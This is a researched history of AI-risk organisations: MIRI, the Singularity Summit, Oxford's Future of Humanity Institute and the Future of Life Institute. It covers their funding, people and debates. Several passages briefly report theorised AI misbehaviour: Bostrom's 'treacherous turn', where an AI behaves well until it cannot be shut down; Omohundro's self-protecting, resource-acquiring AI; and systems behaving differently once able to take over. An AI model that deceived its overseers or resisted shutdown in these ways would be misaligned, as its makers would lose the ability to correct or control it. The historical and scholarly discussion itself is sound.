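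Many of these donors made their money in technology, but few ran companies building advanced AI. Donations from cryptocurrency fortunes let the institute oppose the whole AI industry without needing money from it. But its largest donor is anonymous, so outsiders cannot check that person's other interests.

### From research to public warning

MIRI writes in its history that its leaders began to worry in 2017 that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. They added a research programme that involved more engineering, but by 2020 they no longer expected either the new programme or the older work to succeed in time. After the release of ChatGPT, many more people were willing to discuss extinction from AI, and in 2023 the institute began to address the general public.

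MIRI made this its first priority in 2024. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that the institute had become more pessimistic about solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) described the goal more bluntly as convincing the major powers to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide".

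A new technical governance team wrote about how countries could verify an agreement on AI, and about what safety tests can and cannot show. A member of the communications team told Roko, an Effective Altruism Forum user, that the institute still did some alignment research, but much less than before. The institute also worked in Washington, within the limits on lobbying by charities.

The institute's disappointment with its own research is not strong evidence that everyone else's will fail, since Open Philanthropy's advisers had doubted from the start that this particular mathematics would help with deep learning. The institute's case for a shutdown therefore depends on the wider claim that no existing method can reliably control the goals of a system more intelligent than its makers. It also depends on governments being able to enforce a ban. Muehlhauser doubted this in 2012, pointing out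 that AI research needs only "a few computers", whereas nuclear weapons need rare materials that inspectors can track. Training the most advanced models now takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which makes a ban easier to monitor than he expected.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book adapts the Friendly AI argument to modern systems. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky had mostly imagined programmers writing down the wrong goal. He and Soares now point out that nobody writes down the goals of a large neural network. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, but this doesn't tell them what it will pursue when it has more power and new options. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured people who had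 more children but produced people who invented contraception.

They call for an international treaty to stop work on superintelligence. An international authority would monitor advanced chips, and keeping more than eight of the best chips of 2024 outside its supervision would be illegal. Countries would also have to stop publishing research that made powerful AI cheaper to build. If a state refused to comply and kept building a dangerous data centre, they say, the others should be prepared to destroy it, even at the risk of war.

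The book reached the New York Times bestseller list. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, endorsed it as "clearly written and compelling". In *New Scientist*, Jacob Aron called its arguments superficially appealing but fatally flawed. William MacAskill, who also takes AI risk very seriously, objected that the book relied too much on the comparison with evolution. He argued that developers can examine an AI, retrain it and test it many times, which evolution could not do with people, and that an AI's goals might be slightly wrong without being catastrophic. Yudkowsky and Soares think testing will not be enough, because a system too weak to take over may behave differently from one that can.

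The institute gained another large donor in 2026, also an anonymous Ethereum investor. Its list of major donors appears to be ordered from largest to smallest, which would put this donor's total between $1.6 million and $5.4 million.

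## The Singularity Summit and Singularity University

The Singularity Summit was a yearly public conference on AI, life extension and other new technologies, which the Singularity Institute helped to run from 2006 to 2012. Email lists mostly reached people who already cared about these subjects, but the Summit could also attract investors and philosophers who would never have joined one. They could come for a famous scientist's talk, then hear Eliezer Yudkowsky speak and argue with him over lunch. Reporters could also cover the Summit as an event. In December 2012 the institute sold it to Singularity University, a Californian training organisation that Ray Kurzweil had co-founded.

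### From Stanford to New York

The first Summit took place on 13 May 2006 at Stanford University, and admission was free. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches about people and computers, hosted it. Yudkowsky (2006) sent the press release to the extropian list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* and warned that seats were going fast. The release lists six co-sponsors: the Singularity Institute, Kurzweil's website, Peter Thiel's hedge fund Clarium Capital, the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, the design studio MINE, and the Stanford Transhumanist Association, a student chapter of the World Transhumanist Association.

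Sources disagree about whose event the Stanford summit was. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a blog post from the month before, called the institute the "principal driving force". Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director, wrote in to say it was a Stanford event. But Emerson was the first press contact on the release and moderated the day with Thiel, and MIRI's *Singularity Summit* names the institute, Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders. Probably Stanford was the formal host and the institute did much of the organising. Emerson had good reason to stress the university's part, since its name carried more weight than a small charity's.

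A reader of the same blog noticed that the institute's website still included a promise to "accelerate the arrival of the Singularity", and asked why people who feared a disaster wanted to hasten it. Emerson answered that parts of the site were four or five years out of date.

In 2007 the Summit moved to San Francisco, grew to two days and charged $50. Emerson (2007) explained in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* that such an event would normally cost hundreds of dollars and that the institute had kept the price low to attract a crowd. Bailey (2007), writing for Reason in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported that about 600 people came. In 2009 the Summit went to New York. Boyd Myers (2009), writing for Forbes in *Machine Intelligence*, reported that more than 800 people attended and that a weekend ticket cost $498.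 By comparison, the Extropy Institute's third conference, in 1997, drew 165 people.

### Tickets, gifts and a dinner

The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, according to *SIAI* (2011), an analysis of the institute's tax filings that a prospective donor posted on LessWrong. Tickets covered less than a third of that: even if everyone paid, 600 people at $50 each brought in only $30,000. Three donors gave the institute a total of $323,000 that year: Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000.

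The New York tickets were worth far more. At full price, 800 of them would have raised $398,400, or 63% of the $631,794 that the institute received from all sources in 2009, a total it reported to Karnofsky (2011) after an interview. Actual ticket sales probably raised much less, because speakers and journalists don't usually pay to get in. The Summit also had costs, and staff told Karnofsky that it was only "slightly" profitable, while Thiel alone had given $250,000 over the previous year.

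So the conference covered its costs but raised little money for anything else. If it had much financial value, that came from the donors who met the institute there. *SIAI* makes this case, and its author decided to donate after studying the accounts, but tax filings cannot show which gifts began with a conversation at a Summit.

In late 2010 Thiel tried a more direct way of raising money, a fundraising dinner called Breakthrough Philanthropy. Eight non-profit organisations with radical ideas about technology, government and human life presented their work to wealthy guests. The groups could reach donors without relying on them to attend a conference, and Thiel vouched for them. Fight Aging! had already remarked in 2006 on the "cachet" that his support brought "in monied circles". Thiel organised a similar event, Fast Forward, in December 2011.

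### Who spoke and what they argued about

MIRI lists 31 talks and panels for 2009. Singularity Institute staff gave only five of the talks, including one by Yudkowsky on cognitive biases and "giant risks" and two by the researcher Anna Salamon. Other speakers from the movement included Kurzweil, Anders Sandberg, Robin Hanson and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research to end ageing. Established academics with other interests also spoke. Ed Boyden of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology talked about controlling brain cells with light, the psychologist Gary Marcus about the faults of the human mind, and the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber about theories of intelligence and curiosity. Stephen Wolfram, who runs a software company, took part in a conversation about the singularity. Thiel gave a talk on economics and joined a panel on venture capital.

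More researchers from large companies spoke in other years. Peter Norvig of Google and Sam Adams of IBM spoke in 2007, and Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, spoke in 2008. David Ferrucci, who led IBM's work on the quiz-playing system Watson, spoke in 2011. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, spoke in 2010, the year they met Thiel through the Summit.

Some of these guests disagreed with their hosts. In 2007 Norvig pointed out that world economic output had grown at a fairly steady rate for a century, and that life expectancy showed no acceleration either. Kurzweil replied that his forecasts were mainly about information technology, and that output figures miss improvements in quality. For example, a basic Apple computer cost $2,275 in 1977, and a much better one cost $1,149 thirty years later. This is a fair point about computers, but it does not address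 life expectancy.

At the same meeting, Steve Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would protect itself and acquire resources, an argument he later published in a 2008 paper. Peter Voss, the former Extro panellist, made the boldest forecast, that human-level AI would "almost certainly" arrive in less than ten years and quite likely in less than five. Bailey was sympathetic and ended by urging readers to support the institute. But he rejected James Hughes's suggestion that only governments should be allowed to own such AI, because he trusted governments even less.

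A famous scientist's appearance at the Summit was weak evidence that the scientist agreed with the institute. Karnofsky told the institute's staff that many impressive people spoke there but few endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out. The staff replied by naming two supporters, Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, both investors and donors rather than AI researchers.

Reporters in New York were divided. Boyd Myers found the speakers' vision "a little horrifying at times" but well meant. She noticed how much of the event was about money. Two hedge fund managers had flown in from London because they thought the singularity mattered to their long-term investments. Thiel told the audience that the financial crisis was really a crisis of technology, because people had lent against future growth that had not come. Many engineers stayed away. A doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley told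 Boyd Myers that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the singularity.

A writer for The New Atlantis was harsher about a panel of Thiel, Yudkowsky and de Grey on changing the world. The writer thought Yudkowsky condescending, even though the audience was overwhelmingly on his side, and complained of "celebrity worship and ego stroking". Thiel came across best. When de Grey recommended embarrassing people who defended ageing, Thiel answered that they might have deep-seated reasons for their beliefs and that he preferred to explain his own.

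### David Chalmers and the philosophers

One talk from the 2009 Summit received lasting attention in universities. David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher who works on consciousness, spoke on "Simulation and the singularity" and then wrote a paper for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, says that the invitation to the Summit "spurred" him to think further about the subject. This is first-hand evidence of the Summit's influence, but he had already been interested in the idea since he was a student, and had come across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997.

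Chalmers thought that academics had neglected the singularity, perhaps because it sounded so speculative. He wanted to state the case so clearly that anyone who rejected it would have to say which step was wrong. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

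1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. So there will be AI++ within a few centuries.

Each premise allows for "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would be an AI. The second assumes that whatever method produces AI, such as machine learning, can probably be extended. The third assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines.

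That last assumption is the easiest to doubt. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that machines could keep improving forever without the total gain ever passing a fixed limit. For example, if the first machine designs one that is 10 points better on some scale, the next adds 5 points, the next 2.5, and so on, the total gain never reaches 20 points. Chalmers answered that he had defined each step as having a minimum size, which rules out the shrinking series. But the definition doesn't establish that real machines would keep improving by that much, and Chalmers accepted that a critic could still deny it.

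In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it would more likely than not arrive before 2100.

At a party after a consciousness conference in Tucson in 2010, Chalmers and Uziel Awret agreed that the singularity deserved a special issue of the journal. So many commentaries arrived that they filled two issues (Awret, 2012, *Introduction*). In a reply also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers counted 26 articles, by nine philosophers, eight AI researchers and various others. About four wholeheartedly supported the view that a singularity was likely, eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven were firmly sceptical. Only three of the firm sceptics addressed his arguments in detail.

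Three of the four most favourable articles were by Hutter, Kurzweil and Schmidhuber, who had all spoken at the Summit, whereas none of the seven firm sceptics had. Even so, the exchange introduced the idea to philosophers with no tie to the movement, some of whom, including Daniel Dennett, attacked it. Dennett thought people's dependence on the internet was a more urgent subject. Chalmers replied that if there was even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it.

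### What AI researchers made of it

In 2008, while the Summit was growing, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft set up a panel on the long-term future of AI at the field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), of which he was then president. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 people, including the leading researchers Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz and Tom Mitchell, and Sebastian Thrun, who had spoken at the first Summit. After months of discussion by email and telephone, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, where biologists had debated the safety of genetic engineering in 1975.

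According to the chairs' interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. The members who looked at these questions wanted researchers to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. They also called for more work on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". The rest of the panel studied nearer-term problems, including privacy, criminal uses of AI and who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm.

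The report gives few reasons for its conclusions, so it is better evidence of what leading researchers believed in 2009 than of whether they were right. It also shows that they had noticed the movement. Some panellists thought outsiders felt a sense of urgency, and the chairs gave Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of it as examples.

About five years after the panel, Bart Selman, who had chaired it with Horvitz, recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist, but said that many AI researchers had since changed their minds. The main reason he gave was that machine perception had finally begun to work, so on his account technical progress influenced researchers more than anything they had heard from the movement. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the long-running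 project of that name back to the panel.

In 2008 Ben Goertzel helped start an annual conference on AGI, which gave the movement another way to reach the few engineers working on the subject. People who were trying to build AGI presented technical papers there, and it was much closer to an ordinary academic meeting than the Summit, which the Singularity Institute used to reach the public. Google hosted the 2011 conference. Yudkowsky planned to attend in the hope of finding people for a future Friendly AI team, and two of his colleagues at the institute were preparing work to present.

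### The sale to Singularity University

Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the creator of the X Prize competitions, announced Singularity University in 2009. It began as a non-profit with a ten-week summer programme on using technology to solve large problems, and rented its campus from NASA at Moffett Field in Silicon Valley. It is not accredited and awards no degrees. By 2012 its corporate partners included Google, Cisco, Nokia, General Electric and Genentech. At one time Google gave it $1.5 million a year.

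On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit, along with the Singularity Institute's name and web address. It wanted to expand the conference around its own subjects, which included energy and entrepreneurship. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, said that the word "singularity" had broadened since 2000 and that the money would help him hire mathematicians. The announcement did not give a price.

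The sale suited both sides because they had come to use "singularity" differently. The institute meant an event that could kill everyone. Singularity University taught executives about "exponentially advancing technologies" as an opportunity, and companies are more likely to pay for that. The institute gave up its largest public platform as it was turning to research.

In the same month, Kurzweil joined Google as a director of engineering to work on machine learning and language. The movement's best-known forecaster now had a senior job in the industry he wrote about. His appointment does not show that Google's managers accepted his forecasts, because they could have hired him for his experience building systems that recognise text and speech, which he had done since the 1970s.

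Singularity University became a for-profit company in 2013. In February 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported allegations of sexual harassment, theft and discrimination there, mostly from its early years, and said that it had lost Google's grant. The chief executive replied in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (Nail, 2018) that Google had reduced its support for the summer programme because the company had already decided to suspend and redesign it, and that Google was still funding another of the company's projects. He said that 14 staff had lost their jobs because of the redesign, not because of Google. The company also raised $32 million in 2018, with Boeing among the lead investors.

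In November 2019 Nail left Singularity University and the company planned more job cuts, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits*. It also moved off the NASA site that year. In early 2021 MIT Technology Review reported that COVID-19 had spread at an event in Santa Monica that Diamandis led for a group the company owned. According to the report, the event was mostly maskless and breached a local stay-at-home order.

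The company now sells five-day courses for executives and works through partners abroad. In 2024 and 2025 it organised or took part in summits in Spain, South Africa, Brazil and India.

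## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005 to 2024

The Future of Humanity Institute was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied human enhancement, threats to humanity's survival and the effects of advanced AI. Nick Bostrom directed it from 2005 until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. The institute gave several long-standing transhumanists posts at a famous university, which made it easier for them to reach academics, officials and AI researchers.

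### James Martin's gift

Bostrom came to Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow in 2003, five years after co-founding the World Transhumanist Association. According to *The misfit prodigy*, he heard from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in enhancement, that James Martin planned to pay for research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom then made his case to the university's fundraising office. The money could support a few people for three years. The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy and at first shared offices with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics.

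The institute's early work was close to the association's concerns. On its first website, the institute promised to study how technology "may change human beings and transform the human condition". From 2006 to 2008 its main project was on the ethics of improving people's mental abilities. The European Union paid for it, although the European Commission's experts had been wary of enhancement in 2004.

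In 2006, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord published the "reversal test". If someone thinks that making people more intelligent would be bad, the test is to ask whether making them less intelligent would be good. Someone who rejects both changes needs to explain why the present level is best. One possible answer is that the change itself would be risky.

The institute was open about its links to transhumanism and listed Bostrom's *Transhumanist valuing* (2007) among its publications. Around 2010 it wound down most of its work on enhancement. Sandberg (2024) explains in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that AI and existential risk had come to look more urgent and that the debate on enhancement had settled into fixed positions. This history fits poorly with Gleiberman's view that talk of safety served to make transhumanism respectable, because the institute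 had been publishing openly on enhancement. But Sandberg writes that its senior staff still generally expected humanity, if it survived, to develop into "wondrous and desirable posthumanities".

### Extropians and newcomers

Bostrom began with three paid researchers, including Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist he knew from the extropian list. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology writer who had spoken at the extropians' third conference, joined in 2011. Robin Hanson was a research associate. *The misfit prodigy* names four senior researchers who set the institute's tone, and three of them (Bostrom, Sandberg and Drexler) had been extropians.

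The fourth was Ord, a former computer scientist who had taken up philosophy and was mainly concerned with poverty. He later helped found effective altruism. Most people who joined in the 2010s seem to have come from universities or from effective altruism rather than from transhumanist groups. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, arrived in 2017 to set up a programme on AI governance, which became the institute's largest team. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, ran a two-year programme for young researchers.

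The institute had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the COVID-19 pandemic. By June 2022 it had shrunk to its 2017 size. Turnover was high by design, since Bostrom hired people on two- or three-year contracts and, by Sandberg's estimate, renewed only about 30% of them.

### From the Martin School to Open Philanthropy

The institute's main grants were these:

| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
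| 2006–2012 | James Martin, through the Oxford Martin School | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | Oxford Martin School, for work on future technology | £1.2 million |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, partly with Elon Musk's money | $1.8 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy, general support | $2.0 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy, research and training | up to £13.4 million |
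| 2020 | Open Philanthropy, doctoral students | $0.9 million |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy, young researchers | $3.1 million |

Sandberg calculates that the Martin School provided about 60% of the institute's funding up to 2016, and Amlin and private donors about 20% each. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were exposed to a common failure because they all relied on the same few catastrophe models. The question was useful, but Sandberg says it was "not a natural fit". The European Research Council also gave €2 million for a study of decisions under great uncertainty.

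Open Philanthropy then became by far the largest donor. The eight grants it lists total $20.4 million. The 2018 offer alone was about three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given together over the previous decade. It was the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018).

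Much of the money never arrived or went unspent. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* lists $12.25 million as committed and the rest as conditional on successful hiring. The faculty later froze hiring. The same page names Nick Beckstead as the grant's investigator. He had written reports for the institute a few years earlier, so he knew its work well but was hardly a detached judge of it.

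The new money came with fewer conditions. In the early years, the staff had taken on less relevant projects for the income and felt obliged to write papers that other philosophers would recognise as philosophy. After 2017 they could choose their own subjects, but the institute had come to depend on a single donor whose priorities matched its own.

### Existential risk as an academic subject

Bostrom published the ideas of existential risk and astronomical waste before the Future of Humanity Institute opened, and the institute's closing web page marks the two papers as "pre-FHI", though Sandberg lists both concepts among those "originally invented at FHI". The institute's contribution was to make existential risk a subject academics could work on. In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book of expert chapters on dangers from asteroids to nuclear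 war. The institute held a conference on the subject that year, with Eliezer Yudkowsky among the speakers.

Some of the research was about how to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand pointed out that a calculation may be wrong, and that for very small risks the chance of error matters more than the calculated figure. In an invented example, a study puts the chance that a particle accelerator destroys the Earth at one in a billion. If one such study in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, and the real chance in those cases is one in 10,000, mistakes alone add a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the study's figure. In practice nobody knows the risk if the study is wrong, so the method is better at exposing false confidence than at producing a correct estimate.

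In another paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Thomas Douglas described the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose 20 laboratories are each considering whether to publish a dangerous discovery, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. They therefore recommended that people in this position defer to the group's judgement or set up institutions to decide together. But deference would also stop a single laboratory that was right when the others were wrong.

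Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at the institute, said in *The misfit prodigy* that much of its research was of low quality and perhaps harmful. She objected to studying AI, pandemics and climate change as separate dangers, and wanted more attention to the institutions and incentives that produce all of them. The institute's staff usually replied that such work is worthwhile but unlikely to yield quick results, especially for a small group.

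Other universities took up the subject. At Cambridge, the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Oxford institute's administrator, became its first executive director. At Berkeley, Stuart Russell set up the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016 to do technical research on machines that learn what people want. Price, Rees and Russell were already eminent in established fields when they took up AI risk, whereas Bostrom had made his name by working on it. The Berkeley centre's members included at least one critic of the field, Thomas Krendl Gilbert. In *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), Andrus, Dean, Gilbert and two colleagues complain that AI safety research considers society only when humanity's survival is at stake.

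### "Superintelligence"

In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. He circulated an early manuscript at a January 2011 conference in Oxford whose speakers included Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind. Oxford University Press published the result, *Superintelligence*, in 2014, and it became a New York Times bestseller.

Much of the book's central argument was close to Yudkowsky's case for Friendly AI, but Bostrom set it out as an academic philosopher would and added a good deal. He compared several routes to superintelligence, including copying a human brain into software. He argued that one project might be able to take control of the world if it got far enough ahead. He also coined the term "treacherous turn" for the danger that an AI would behave well only until its makers could no longer shut it down.

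Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised the book in public. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. These endorsements are good evidence that the book reached the people who were about to fund advanced AI, but not that it made them more careful. *The misfit prodigy* raises the possibility that Altman and others would have been less aware of AGI's power if Bostrom had described it less vividly.

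One of the most detailed alternatives came from inside the institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that companies would mostly want AI services that each do a particular job, and that a collection of these could offer the benefits of superintelligence without a single agent pursuing its own goals. Seth Baum, who runs a think tank on catastrophic risk, likewise said in *The misfit prodigy* that AI seemed to be heading towards many systems rather than one that takes over the world, though he acknowledged that this could change. So far, several companies compete, as Drexler and Baum expected, but they now sell agents that act on their own for long periods, which is closer to what Bostrom had in mind.

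### Asking experts when AI would arrive

The institute also pioneered surveys of AI researchers about the future. Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran one in 2012 and 2013, and the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by some time between 2040 and 2050. Some respondents had attended conferences on AGI, and such people are more likely than other researchers to expect it. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni made a similar objection in 2016 and ran his own survey of fellows of the field's main scientific society. Of the 80 who replied, two thirds thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away and a quarter thought it would never come. Dafoe and Russell answered that "more than 25 years" was compatible with Bostrom's figures and was no reason to ignore the risk.

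In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues ran a larger survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. When the question was about automating every job, the answer was about 120 years, although a machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job. The wording clearly made a great difference, so treating either number as a precise forecast would be a mistake.

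Progress has since been faster than most respondents expected. In 2016 they thought AI would probably be able to write a good high-school essay by 2026, but ChatGPT could do so at the end of 2022. When Grace's group repeated the survey in 2023, respondents expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than researchers had said a year before. Sandberg concludes that there is little consensus and good reason to doubt such forecasts, but that knowing what the field believes is still useful.

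### Governments and AI companies

Eight of the institute's researchers presented to the British parliament, and Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in October 2015. Ord contributed to the 2014 report of Britain's chief scientific adviser and to the United Nations' *Human Development Report 2020*, and he advised the Secretary-General's office. In 2021 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord's book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, in a speech to the General Assembly. These invitations and quotations show that officials were listening, but it is harder to name a decision that would have been different without the institute.

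The institute's research on AI governance was aimed more directly at policy. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build powerful AI in which teams can go faster by neglecting safety. In their model, teams take more risks when the winner gets everything. They may also take more risks when they know how far their rivals have got, so openness between competitors is not always safer. A 2018 report on malicious uses of AI grew out of a workshop at the institute and had co-authors from several organisations, including OpenAI.

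The institute's former staff probably spread its ideas more widely than its reports did. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano spent time there before they helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Every major AI company has used the method. Dafoe went to DeepMind, and Jade Leung, from his team, went to OpenAI and then to the British government's AI Safety Institute. *The misfit prodigy* counts dozens of former staff in AI companies, think tanks and government agencies, though some of them would probably have chosen this work anyway.

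### The 1996 email

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent to the extropian list in 1996, when he was 23. In a discussion of offensive ways of speaking, he wrote that black people are "more stupid than whites", and that he liked the sentence and thought it true. He added that this did not mean he disliked black people, and used a racial slur to show how others would hear the remark. Émile Torres had found the email, and Bostrom released it first because he expected someone to use it against him.

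In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the email "disgusting" and said that he had apologised for it within 24 hours. He blamed unequal education, nutrition and health care for some differences in people's abilities. He wrote that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was not his area, and that he would leave the question to others. He rejected eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favoured giving parents wide choice in genetic screening, including for some enhancements.

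Oxford opened an investigation and condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible", as The College Fix reported. It suspended Bostrom and forbade him to contact his colleagues. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere, and he returned to work.

Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that longtermism rests on a form of eugenics. Some effective altruists were also dismayed. One wrote in *Linkpost*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the apology read like damage control and that Bostrom might still hold such views "to some degree". His defenders can cite the university's finding, his prompt apology in 1996 and the nine years between the email and the institute's founding.

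Bostrom weakened his apology by writing that the email did not represent his views "then or now", since in 1996 he had said plainly that he thought the sentence was true. Even so, a director's old email is weak evidence about the work of dozens of researchers, most of whom studied AI, pandemics or ethics. It is more relevant to the institute's work on enhancement. In 2014, Bostrom and Shulman had asked how far parents could raise their children's intelligence by choosing among embryos. Critics regard such selection as eugenics even when parents are free to choose, and they would object to it regardless of the email.

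### Why Oxford closed the institute

In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from raising money and hiring. In late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024. In a public statement quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, the university called the decision "difficult" and thanked the researchers but gave no reason. Bostrom says that the university told him it did not have the capacity to manage the institute, and that the email had played no part.

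Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". An administrator once counted 308 emails needed to get one small grant paid into the institute's account, after the funder and the university had both approved it. A donor also offered to pay to extend the institute's COVID-19 forecasts worldwide, but the project fell through because the university would have found it too hard to accept the money, some of which was for outside software engineers.

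Sandberg also writes that the institute put too little effort into university politics and kept an informal structure for too long. Others who worked there were blunter. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. His resignation letter to Bostrom, which later reached the faculty, said that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. At about this time the institute had asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more independence, which Oxford did not welcome.

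The institute was also a poor match for the faculty, which valued papers in leading philosophy journals and hired people to teach for decades. The institute employed more non-philosophers than philosophers, on short contracts, and wanted to change its subjects quickly.

The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* suggests another cause, the disgrace of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and backer of effective altruism whose business collapsed in late 2022. His fall and the email may both have made Oxford less willing to save the institute, but neither can explain the freeze, which began two years earlier. Hostility to the subject is also an unlikely explanation, because the Global Priorities Institute, which did similar but more conventional research in the same faculty, outlasted Bostrom's institute.

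The governance team had already left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions, and had become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Bostrom founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative in 2024, according to his *CV*. By 2025 Sandberg had joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm, Armstrong had co-founded a company that works on safe AI, and Ord was at Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford that studies the transition to superintelligence. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the philosophy faculty, with an entirely different staff.

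## The Future of Life Institute's conferences, open letters and campaigns

The Future of Life Institute is an American charity that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, above all AI. Five people founded it in 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the psychology researcher Meia Chita-Tegmark, the statistics student Viktoriya Krakovna, and Jaan Tallinn, who also gave money to Yudkowsky's institute. It first won over AI researchers with private meetings and mild statements that nearly all of them could sign. Since 2023 it has addressed much stronger demands to governments and the public.

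### Behind closed doors in Puerto Rico

In *The AI Wars*, an article for the institute, Conn (2015) writes that few AI researchers were worried about safety at the start of 2015. This claim makes the institute look good, since the institute takes some credit for the change, but it is consistent with the AAAI panel's sceptical 2009 report.

Nearly 80 people met in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Professors could therefore discuss an intelligence explosion seriously without their remarks being reported in the press.

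Tegmark was the only founder of the institute on the 11-member scientific organising committee. The other members included the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, the three founders of DeepMind, and Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the 2009 panel. Tallinn paid for the meeting jointly with the institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, both of which he had co-founded.

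The programme began with talks on law, the economy and the prospects for human-level AI, and the first afternoon was about jobs. The session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" came late on the second day. Nick Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk spoke, and Shane Legg, Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky were on the panel. The last morning covered questions such as who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone. Both full days had more than two hours free for talking on the beach.

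Several old members of the movement came to the Puerto Rico meeting, including Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg. The biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) also include a former president of Singularity University. But Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and senior staff from Google attended too. The Singularity Summit had also attracted eminent speakers, but in Puerto Rico eminent researchers helped to run the meeting and then signed an open letter.

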